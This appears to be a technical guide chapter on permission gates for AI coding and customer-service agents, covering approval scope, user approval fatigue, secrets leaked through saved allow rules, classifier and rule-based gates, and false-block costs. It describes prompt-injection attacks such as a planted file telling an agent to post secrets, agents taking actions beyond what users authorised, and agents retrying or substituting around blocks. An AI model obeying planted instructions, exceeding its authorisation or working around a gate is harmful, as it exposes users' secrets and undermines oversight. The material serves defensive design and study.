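Gates for customer-service agents face the same choice between one confirmation per action and one for several. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns written company policies into gates that check tool calls automatically. One of its test policies, from an airline, requires the customer's confirmation for certain actions. The gate treats each confirmation as consumable, so it doesn't stay valid for later calls.

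Without a gate, 66.3% of the agent's state-changing calls broke the airline's policy under a strict reading, and 36.8% did under a more permissive "batch" reading, in which one confirmation can presumably cover a group of changes. The agent's behaviour was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the policy is read. An organisation therefore has to decide what its policy means by "confirm" before it builds a one-shot approval.

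Using up a confirmation after one call can also cause false blocks. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over earlier runs and looked at those in which the agent had completed its task. The worst result across the airline test and a similar one for a retailer was for a tool with six calls, five of which (83.3%) the gate would have refused. They attribute this to the consumption of confirmations. Six calls are too few to estimate a rate, but the explanation is plausible, because a customer who agrees to three changes in one sentence will expect all three to go through.

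A harness can avoid some of these refusals by listing several calls in one prompt and creating a separate approval for each. A developer might approve reads of three configuration files with one answer, and the agent could still read each file only once. This works if the agent knows in advance what it needs and the list is short enough to read.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends asking the user to approve every instance of an action that would otherwise violate the agent's isolation, such as a new network connection. It rejects reusing an earlier approval: "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." This makes sense for network access, because a user who lets the agent contact a server to download a library hasn't agreed to whatever the agent might send there an hour later, perhaps after reading a planted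 instruction.

But NVIDIA reserves repeated prompts for the few calls that cross a boundary. Under its guidance, an agent can read and write ordinary files in its workspace without approval. NVIDIA warns that users who face frequent prompts may approve risky actions without reviewing them.

### How people answer the prompts

A one-time approval is useful only if the person sometimes says no for the right reason. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that casts doubt on whether people do. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, a prompt showed an obviously dangerous command, which never ran, in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer.

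The testers stopped it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | The classifier blocked it | The classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **The tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **The tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic reports the 800 and the 6, and the other two numbers can be calculated from the totals. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so in this test, having a person review whatever the classifier let through would have added very little protection.

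Testers also became less attentive during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which a third of practitioners said they had become less careful over time. The decline also suggests that each needless prompt makes the next important one less effective. But even the early rate was low, so showing fewer prompts can't by itself make users reliable reviewers.

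These percentages may not apply directly to developers at work. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad decision. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer who sees a request for their own company's production settings might look more closely. But a request to read a settings file looks much less alarming than a clearly dangerous command, so some developers may do even worse than the testers.

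Anthropic published the study when it made the classifier the default, and gives no false-block rate for this test. The comparison with the classifier needs that rate, because a gate that refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The result shows that the testers missed most dangerous commands, but not how much useful work the classifier would have stopped to catch them.

Figures from ordinary use also support this, though less clearly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is little evidence of how closely they read the prompts, because most prompts probably concern safe commands that should be approved. Anthropic contrasts it with the plans that Claude presents for approval, 39% of which users reject. Users evidently do read some of what an agent shows them. But they can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the higher rejection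 rate doesn't prove that they would notice a security problem in it.

All this weakens the case for asking each time but doesn't remove it. If a developer wrongly approves one read of `config/production.yml`, a one-time approval exposes only what the file contains at that moment. A standing approval would also allow reads in later sessions and after the contents change. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

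### What standing approvals leave behind

Many users respond to repeated prompts by approving broad sets of commands in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. An interpreter runs whatever program the agent gives it, so a rule for `python *` permits almost anything. Auto mode therefore suspends such broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

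62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode, where the design of an approval makes no difference because nobody sees the prompt.

Standing approvals can also leak secrets, as the security company Apiiro found in November 2026. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* describes the mechanism. When a user chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code sometimes saves the exact command instead of a pattern. If the command contains a password, the allow rule does too:

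```json
"allow": [
  "Bash(npm test *)",
  "Bash(PGPASSWORD='example-only' psql -h db.shop.example -c 'select 1')"
]
```

The second rule is narrower, since it permits only one command, which checks the database connection, but it also contains the password. The pattern `npm test *` leaves out whatever followed `test`, so it can't store a secret that was there. Preferring narrow rules can therefore leave secrets in plain text if the harness stores its rules that way.

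Apiiro examined 104,185 public copies of `.claude/settings.local.json` on GitHub and found 1,379 distinct secrets in 1,122 of them, about 1%. The secrets included 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud services. One organisation's file contained the owner password for a medical-records app's database.

The total rises to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories when Apiiro adds older versions of the files, settings that teams share deliberately, and saved chat transcripts. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* links all 2,539 to Claude Code settings, but only some come from the current local files. Apiiro didn't test whether the credentials worked, although one of the organisations it contacted confirmed that its key had been live.

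The risk seems to grow with the number of saved approvals. According to KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026), one in ten files larger than 8 KB contained a real secret, but fewer than one in 500 files below 500 bytes did. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with recent Claude models and concluded that it comes from the harness, so switching to a better model wouldn't fix it.

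To keep the file out of version control, Claude Code adds it, on creation, to the list of files that Git ignores on that user's computer. But as Cybernews explains, this list isn't copied with the project. It doesn't help when someone clones the project on another machine, or when the file is already under version control.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, argued that people must have created and committed the exposed files by hand. GitGuardian, another security company, disagrees. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian checked about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. This is good evidence that the harness wrote the rules, but it doesn't show who committed the files. Apiiro found that in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, a commit that changed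 the file listed Claude as co-author.

GitGuardian's own count is much larger because it covers everything pushed to GitHub since January 2025, including files that people later removed. GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials, of which 5,343 worked when it detected them. The monthly number fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October. GitGuardian doesn't know why, so the problem may not be solved.

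These files also turn up on npm, a public registry for JavaScript code. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports an earlier search of about 46,500 npm packages by the security company Lakera. Lakera found the settings file in 428 of them, and 33 of the files contained live credentials.

Secret scanners catch only some secrets. Of Apiiro's 1,122 files, gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog 643, and both missed 215. These scanners look for recognisable key formats, but a password inside a command may look like any other word.

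A developer who finds a secret in a saved rule should replace the secret first, because deleting the rule leaves copies in the project's history. Several measures make a repeat less likely:

- Add `.claude/settings.local.json` to the project's own `.gitignore`, which travels with the code.
- Have the server reject the file. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends a rule with the pattern `(^|/)\.claude/settings\.local\.json$`. It checks only newly added files, so the team has to remove existing copies first.
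- Keep passwords out of commands. A command can refer to an environment variable, a named value that the system supplies when the command runs, so that a saved rule contains only the name.
- Choose the one-time approval for any command that does contain a secret.

Harness developers could keep secrets out of saved approvals by storing a keyed fingerprint of the exact command instead of its text, with the key kept outside the project. The harness would still recognise the same command next time. It would also need to show a description with the secret removed, or users couldn't tell what they had allowed.

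### Choosing a scope

A prompt is worth its interruption when the answer could reasonably be no and a wrong yes would do real harm.

| Scope | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One call | The call could expose a secret or have an effect that nobody can undo | Reading `config/production.yml`, or posting to a public site |
| Rest of the session | Similar calls recur during one task, and the developer reviews the result | Editing source files under version control |
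| Saved pattern | The calls are routine, the rule contains no secret, and the user accepts everything it matches | `npm test *`, with the sandbox turned on |
| Whole tool | No argument that the agent could choose would do harm | A tool that only lists the project's open issues |

Suppose a session involves 40 edits, 30 test runs, two posts to a public site and one read of `config/production.yml`. Asking about each call would mean 73 prompts, and the important ones might come after the developer had stopped reading. The number drops to five if the developer approves all the edits once for the session and saves one pattern for the tests. Three of those five prompts are for the posts and the config read, which deserve attention.

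Even then, the study gives little reason to rely on the developer's answer alone. If a mistaken approval would be disastrous or nobody is there to answer, a deny rule is safer. For `config/production.yml`, the developer may be able to avoid the choice by moving the database password to a separate file and denying access to that file. The agent can then read the sign-in address without a prompt.

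## Adding checks that look beyond the path

Moving the database password to its own file works because the developer knows where the password is. But a colleague may have pasted it into `notes.txt` while fixing a fault, and a rule for the password file doesn't cover that copy. A path also doesn't show why the agent is requesting a file or where the contents will go next.

| What the path leaves out | Example | What a check would need |
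|---|---|---|
| The file's content | `notes.txt` contains a live password | The text, and a way to recognise secrets in it |
| The user's request | The user asked for a fix to the login test, and the agent starts deleting branches | The user's messages |
| Earlier calls | The agent posts to an issue tracker after reading `config/production.yml` | A record of the session |
| The destination | A `git push` goes to a public repository | A list of trusted destinations |

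Content scanning covers the first row. Deterministic gates, which compare a call's arguments with recorded facts, suit the last two rows. Checking a call against the user's request usually needs a classifier gate, in which a second model judges the call in context.

### Scanning text for secrets

A content scanner searches text for strings that look like passwords or keys. It can settle some cases that path patterns can't. A PEM file, for example, labels each item it holds as a certificate or a private key, so a scanner can block `certs/server.pem` and let `certs/ca-public.pem` through.

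Help Net Security's *Product showcase* describes a GitGuardian scanner that runs through the hooks of Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The scanner checks the user's message before the model receives it and each tool call before it runs, and can block either. It also checks the output of each call, but at that point it only notifies the user.

| When the scan runs | What it can examine | What it can still prevent |
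|---|---|---|
| Before the user's message goes out | The message | The model receiving a secret from the message |
| Before the tool call | The arguments, and the file if the hook opens it | The call itself |
| After the tool call | The output | The model receiving the secret, if the hook can replace the output |

If a failing test prints the database password, scanning the command before it runs won't catch this, because `npm test` doesn't contain the password. A scan of the tool's output finds the password afterwards, but if the test also sent it to a logging service, no later check can undo that.

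The model, however, receives the output only when the harness passes it on. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Hooks*, Claude Code has let hooks replace the output of any tool since May 2026, whereas previously they could do this only for MCP tools. A hook can therefore replace the password with a placeholder before the text enters the context. If the hook can only send a notification, the user has to change the password.

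The placeholder should be obvious, such as `[removed by secret scan]`, or the agent may mistake it for the real setting. The agent could also write the placeholder back to the file and destroy the only copy of the key. A deny rule for edits to that file prevents this.

GitGuardian's scanner detects more than 500 types of secret, but the article gives no error rates, and the two scanners in Apiiro's search missed many secrets. A scanner is therefore most useful for secrets in unexpected places, while known secret files still need deny rules. Scanners also cause false blocks. GitGuardian's users can tell it to ignore a finding, but future scans will ignore it too, so they should first check that the string is harmless.

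### Testing a call against recorded facts

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested deterministic gates on 50 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. The agent has a written policy, but the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

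Each gate is a short function that reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. It doesn't use a model. With four gates, the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. Repeating the experiment with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain.

Reddy and colleagues also compared each rejected call with the benchmark's correct solution. If the solution contained the same call, they counted the rejection as a false block.

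| What the gate refuses | Calls refused | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations that the fare, timing or insurance doesn't permit | 161 | 0 |
| Changes to a record the agent hasn't read in this session | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong baggage charges, and removal of bags | 42 | 40 |
| Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

Of the 302 refusals, 60 were false, and 40 of those came from the baggage gate. A badly written deterministic gate repeats the same mistake every time. The cancellation gate accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate.

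The evidence comes from one airline, and the tests included no tasks that were new to the people who wrote the gates. In a similar test with a retailer, whose tools already enforce many of its rules, gates brought no measurable benefit. A coding agent is probably closer to the airline, because a shell runs any valid command, even one that breaks the project's rules.

A developer could use the same idea to control what the agent posts after it has read the production settings:

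```python
def check(tool, args, facts):
    if tool != "create_issue" or not facts["read_production_config"]:
        return None
    if facts["visibility"].get(args["repo"]) == "private":
        return None
    return ("Rule public-posts: this session has read production settings. "
            "Ask the user to review and post the issue.")
```

`None` means the gate doesn't block the call. One hook would record that the agent has read `config/production.yml`, and another would run this function before the agent creates an issue. The developer keeps the list of private repositories somewhere the agent can't change it. If a repository isn't on the list, the gate blocks the call.

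Yu and colleagues distinguish a precondition, which blocks a call until a fact is established, from a prohibition, which blocks a call only while a condition holds. If a repository's status is unknown, the rule "post only to private repositories" blocks the call, but "never post to public repositories" lets it through.

### From a written policy to rules

Writing gates by hand takes time, so NOMOS, the system by Yu and colleagues, derives them from a written policy. A language model reads the policy five times, each time proposing rules that use conditions from a fixed list. Ordinary code then repairs or rejects rules that can't work and keeps only those proposed in most of the five passes.

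One retail clause required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. NOMOS removed those two tools from the rule. Its code repaired or rejected 37% of the model's proposed rules for the airline and 13% for the retailer. In a separate trial without these checks, eight of 14 airline rules could never have worked.

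NOMOS also replays recorded conversations to test its rules, because a rule can run correctly and still misstate the policy. In one rule for a telecom company, the model had reversed a policy clause and forbidden payment requests for overdue bills. The replay showed that this rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent had completed its task.

The share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. The airline agent made only a third as many changes as before but completed at least as many tasks.

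The gates did less well at preserving harmless work in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads:

| Type of work | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate | Harmless tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
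| Slack messages | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The Slack result follows from a rule that lets the agent act only on targets the user has named. Many legitimate Slack tasks, like the attacks, involve a link or channel the agent finds while reading. Coding agents also follow links they find in documentation, so this rule would probably cause many false blocks for them.

Yu and colleagues have published the rules but not the NOMOS program, so other researchers can inspect what the gate enforced but can't rerun it. If the model overlooks a clause in the policy, the gate doesn't enforce that clause and gives no warning, so someone has to compare the finished rules with the policy.

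*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that also uses a model while the agent works, but only to extract features of each call, such as whether an address came from the user or from untrusted content. Fixed rules then decide whether the call runs. Before deployment, a program called a solver searches all combinations of these features for one that would break a safety requirement.

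The solver can prove that the rules are consistent with the requirements, but not that the model will classify an address correctly. If the model labels an attacker's address as the user's, the rules may approve the call.

With ActGov, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo with any of four agent models, but only 3% to 7% had succeeded without a defence, so there was little to prevent. With one of the models, DeepSeek-v4-pro, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 87.8% to 75.5%. The drop was far larger when Zhang and colleagues used the AgentDojo rules on a different benchmark, where the same model completed 10% of the harmless tasks, compared with 76.7% without a gate. Rules developed on that benchmark's own tasks raised this to 60%. A team that adds new tools or takes on a different kind of work should therefore expect to develop its rules again.

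### How auto mode judges a call

Deterministic gates can test only facts that someone thought to record. If a user says "clean up old branches", no recorded fact shows whether they meant to include branches on the shared server. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to decide such questions.

Most calls never reach it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and its current documentation describe this order:

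1. Deny rules and explicit ask rules come first.
2. Claude Code lets calls run if they match a narrow allow rule or use a tool on its built-in safe list. That list includes the tools for reading and searching files.
3. Edits inside the project folder also run, because the user can review them through version control.
4. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

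In this design, the agent's file tool can read `.env` without going through the classifier, so blocking that read still requires a deny rule in auto mode. Project files that the agent must not change also need a rule.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive argument could lead the classifier to approve a bad call. It also removes tool results, which may contain planted instructions. If a file contains an instruction to post `.env` to a website "for validation", the classifier never receives that file, but it can detect that the agent is about to send secrets to an address the user didn't mention.

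Without tool results, however, the classifier can't check whether an agent that tries to cancel "job abc123" found that ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. This produced the fewest misses, but the classifier blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

A separate program scans tool results for prompt injection before the agent receives them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context.

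The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage examines the same information with more detailed reasoning and makes the final decision.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the restriction. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If nobody is there to approve calls, it ends the run, so repeated false blocks can stop an unattended task. Users can make false blocks less likely by listing their organisation's trusted repositories, storage and domains in the settings.

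Some teams combine auto mode with other controls. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use deny rules for the most dangerous commands. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to approving each call when working on production systems. About 10% of Gusto's session transcripts contain a block. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

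### What the error rates measure

In March 2026, Anthropic published the classifier's error rates on three samples:

| Sample | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

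The second stage removes most false blocks but lets more dangerous calls through. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because the sample contains only 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. That interval also assumes the 52 actions are typical. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

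In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Users can reduce this risk by saying exactly what the agent may change and what it must leave alone.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information. Before a push or pull request, the classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. It also receives the repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work. The classifier should now never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, even at the user's request. For these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

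Anthropic also commissioned tests from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. That result includes attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic. On a separate set that Anthropic never received, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the shared examples.

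A second company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a gate, so we can learn very little about the classifier from this test. The comparison is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Codex's automatic reviewer reduced the success rate of attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%.

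*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found a far higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks. This is consistent with Anthropic's 17%, because a miss rate depends on which dangerous actions are in the sample. For example, a gate that misses 10% of clear cases and 60% of ambiguous ones would miss 15% overall if one case in ten were ambiguous, and 60% if all of them were.

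The two studies also counted different things. Anthropic collected actions that had caused concern in its employees' real sessions. Ji and colleagues wrote tasks that left the target or the risk unclear, and their overall rate includes project edits that the classifier doesn't review. Neither figure predicts another team's miss rate. A team that often gives the agent short, vague instructions should expect more misses than one that names the files, branches and servers it means.

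## Counting the cost of false blocks and misses

A team that has measured its gate's rates of false blocks and misses on its own work still doesn't know whether the gate is worth having. Agents make far more harmless calls than harmful ones, so even if a gate blocks only a small fraction of the harmless calls, most of the calls it blocks can still be harmless.

### Four rates and one example

Suppose a team's agents make 10,000 tool calls, of which 20 are harmful. Its gate stops 0.4% of the harmless calls and misses 17% of the harmful ones, the rates Anthropic published for auto mode's classifier. On average, this is the result:

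| | The gate stops the call | The gate lets the call run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful calls** | 16.6 | 3.4 | 20 |
| **Harmless calls** | 39.9 | 9,940.1 | 9,980 |

Four rates summarise the table:

| Rate | Calculation | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Harmful calls ÷ all calls | 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2% |
| False-block rate | Harmless calls stopped ÷ all harmless calls | 39.9 ÷ 9,980 = 0.4% |
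| Miss rate | Harmful calls let through ÷ all harmful calls | 3.4 ÷ 20 = 17% |
| Precision | Harmful calls stopped ÷ all calls stopped | 16.6 ÷ 56.5 = 29% |

A gate with the same miss rate and a false-block rate of 5% would stop 499 harmless calls. Its precision would be 3.2%, meaning that about 30 out of every 31 blocks would be mistakes. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, because a gate that let everything run would be right on 99.8% of these calls.

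Published figures are hard to compare because they use different denominators. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and a reviewing model judged the other 720. It refused seven, which is 1% of the actions it reviewed but 0.07% of all actions. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, says that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. None of these figures is a false-block rate, because they don't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones.

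### Why alarms about rare events are often wrong

Intrusion detection systems, which search computer activity for signs of an attack, have had this problem for decades. A UT Austin lecture points out that it is easy to build a system that detects every attack or one that never raises a false alarm, but hard to build one that does both. A system can catch every attack by flagging everything, or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing.

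In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out how low the false-alarm rate has to be. The calculation uses Bayes' theorem. For a permission gate with base rate p, false-block rate f and miss rate m, it gives:

precision = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

Axelsson's example is a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that caught both would still need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of one in 1,000, staff would get 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms would be genuine.

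When harm is this rare, the false-alarm rate affects precision far more than the detection rate does. In the 10,000-call example, eliminating every miss would raise precision only from 29% to 33%, while halving the false blocks would raise it to 45%.

A test set with many harmful cases can therefore make a gate look more precise than it will be in use. *StepShield* (2026) compares monitors for agents on a test set in which 8.1% of cases are harmful. A monitor based on a language model has a false-positive rate of 5.6%, and 60% of its alerts are correct. For a pattern-based monitor, the figures are 78% and 8.9%. *StepShield* calls its base rate realistic, but at the 0.2% rate in the example above, only about 3% of the language-model monitor's alerts would be correct.

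Nobody has published a good estimate of how many tool calls are harmful. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. This suggests a rate below one session in 10,000, but OpenAI was looking for misaligned behaviour, which wouldn't include every careless read of a password file. *Wink* (2026) found misbehaviour in about 29% of 42,920 coding sessions, but it counted ignored instructions and failed tool calls, most of which a permission gate wouldn't need to stop. A team has to define "harmful" before it can estimate its own base rate.

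### What each catch costs

Suppose a false block takes three minutes of somebody's time. OpenAI's snapshot makes this assumption plausible. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If each of those three took seven minutes to resolve, the average over all seven would be three minutes.

Dividing the time lost to false blocks by the number of harmful calls stopped gives the price of one catch. The miss rate is 17% in every row:

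| Harmful calls | False-block rate | Precision | Time per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 29% | 7 minutes |
| 20 in 10,000 | 5% | 3.2% | 90 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 24 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 0.02% | 301 hours |

The last figure is more than seven weeks of full-time work. Whether that is too much depends on what a harmful call would have cost. Let C be the cost of one false block and L the loss that the gate prevents by stopping one harmful call. Over N calls, the false blocks cost N(1 − p)fC and the catches save Np(1 − m)L. The gate pays for itself when the savings exceed the cost. N cancels out, which leaves:

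L > C × (1 − p)f / [p(1 − m)]

If an hour of work costs $100, the break-even loss is about $150 in the second row and $30,000 in the fourth. Neither gate is worth using to protect a test account key that takes ten minutes to replace. Losing the password to a database of customer records could easily cost more than $30,000, so even the gate in the fourth row might be worth its 301 hours. An organisation may also reasonably pay more than the break-even price to avoid a loss it couldn't survive, as people do when they buy insurance.

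L includes only losses that this gate prevents. If a deny rule or the sandbox would have stopped the same call anyway, the gate saves nothing by stopping it too. The formula also treats correct blocks as free, although somebody may have to check those as well. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, include that cost when they decide which bugs OpenAI's automatic code reviewer should report:

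P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

They chose to report fewer real bugs in exchange for more reliable comments, because they expect users to bypass a noisy tool.

When choosing between two gates, a team should compare the extra catches with the extra false blocks. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier, used alone, stops 8.5% of harmless calls and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. In the example with 20 harmful calls, it stops only about two more harmful calls than both stages together, but about 808 more harmless ones. Those false blocks take more than 19 hours for each additional catch. The average over all its catches is 2.3 hours, which can make the first stage alone look acceptable. The 19-hour figure is rough because the difference in miss rates comes from about five of the 52 actions Anthropic tested.

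Applying a strict gate to fewer calls often saves time. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 calls send data to another computer, and 15 of the 20 harmful calls are among them. If the gate with 5% false blocks checks only those 200, it stops about nine harmless calls and 12 harmful ones. Precision rises to 57%, and the time spent per harmful call stopped is about two minutes. The five harmful calls outside the 200 need a different control, such as deny rules for the files they would read.

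### What happens over a long session

Even a small false-block rate adds up over a long task. In a session of 400 harmless calls, a 5% rate produces 20 false blocks on average, and a 0.4% rate produces 1.6. If each false block takes three minutes, the total is an hour at 5% and about five minutes at 0.4%.

At a false-block rate of 5%, about half of such sessions would reach auto mode's limit of 20 blocks. At 0.4%, hardly any would, but if false blocks were independent, about 80% of sessions would still have at least one. According to Anthropic, the agent usually has to retry only once after a false block, and long tasks would be impractical if every false block ended the session.

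The three-minute estimate for a false block is far too low when nobody is there to help. Vorwerck describes an agent at Nuro that an engineer started at 10 p.m. and that worked until 5 a.m. If a false block had stopped it at 11 p.m., the engineer would have lost six hours of the agent's work and not found out until morning.

Research on robots and other agents that act through a body shows a similar effect on whole tasks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that an agent completed 61.87% of its safe tasks without a guardrail, 50.67% with a guardrail that wrongly flagged 18.12% of harmless instructions, and 45.15% with a version that wrongly flagged 26.76%.

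### Why the same people keep getting blocked

False blocks aren't spread evenly over sessions. A path rule makes the same mistake every time an agent asks for the same file, and an agent that needs the file will probably ask again. The roughly 40 false blocks in the first example might be distributed like this:

| Type of task | Harmless calls | False blocks | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
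| Writing new features | 7,000 | 4 | 0.06% |
| Updating documentation | 2,480 | 1 | 0.04% |
| Fixing deployment settings | 500 | 35 | 7% |
| **All tasks** | **9,980** | **40** | **0.4%** |

The person who maintains the deployment settings can expect 28 false blocks in a 400-call session, while most colleagues will hardly notice the gate. If the team looks only at the average, that person's complaints will sound exaggerated.

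Several studies have found this kind of clustering. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested gates for a retailer's customer-service agents, including Policy-Guard, which reads the conversation before allowing or blocking a call. In 1,242 harmless conversations, Policy-Guard blocked 322 calls that the task authorised. It let 175 of them through later, once the agent had completed a missing step such as asking the customer for confirmation. It never approved the other 147, which occurred in 101 conversations, and the agent failed its task in 100 of those. In the remaining 92% of conversations, every authorised call was eventually allowed.

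The rate of false blocks also depends on the type of work. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) tests guards on groups of models that debate a problem. One guard, in which the models check their own reasoning, blocked 1.4% of harmless debates on a benchmark of following instructions, 22.5% on programming and 28.6% on competition mathematics. The unweighted average over all six benchmarks is 12%, which is far from all three of these rates.

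Fixing some false blocks may not help the people who have the most, because a task with three flagged calls stays flagged if only two are cleared. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) added a second model to review flagged calls. The share of harmless calls that were flagged fell by 8.4 percentage points, but the share of harmless tasks with at least one flagged call fell by only 3.9 points, to about a third.

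### Costs that don't show up as blocks

A false block can waste more than the time it takes to answer a prompt, because the agent may keep retrying. In one airline task, Reddy and colleagues found that the agent repeatedly ran into the same rejection instead of looking for a permitted plan, and it failed all five attempts.

The agent may also find a worse substitute. If a gate stops the agent from reading the settings file that contains the sign-in service's address, the agent might take an address from old documentation. The change may look finished until customers can't sign in. The gate's log shows only one block, so whoever investigates the fault may never connect it to that block.

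False blocks also affect users. Axelsson cites a 1948 source observing that guards become lax when they are used to false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators lose all faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. For each gate in the first example, more than half of the blocks are false.

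Trębacz and colleagues report that users frustrated by the coding agent Codex's approval requests switch to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox enforces no limits. Others write broad allow rules. Inside OpenAI, for example, a sizable minority of users let Codex run every command that starts with `python` outside the sandbox. These users still count as having a gate in the statistics, but the gate checks much less of what their agents do.

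This can make a stricter gate less effective than a lenient one. Suppose the strict gate misses only 10% of harmful calls but annoys a quarter of its users so much that they turn it off. If all users make similar calls, it stops 13.5 of the 20 harmful calls, while the lenient gate, which misses 17% but which everyone keeps on, stops 16.6. The strict gate loses its advantage once about 8% of calls run without it.

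*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma of staff who receive many false alarms. Responding to every alarm is expensive, but ignoring them makes the system useless. The paper proposes policies that include waiting before responding. A permission gate can't wait to see what happens, because the harm may be done as soon as the model receives a key. But it can examine a suspicious call more carefully before blocking it, as auto mode does in its second stage.

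### Logging before enforcing

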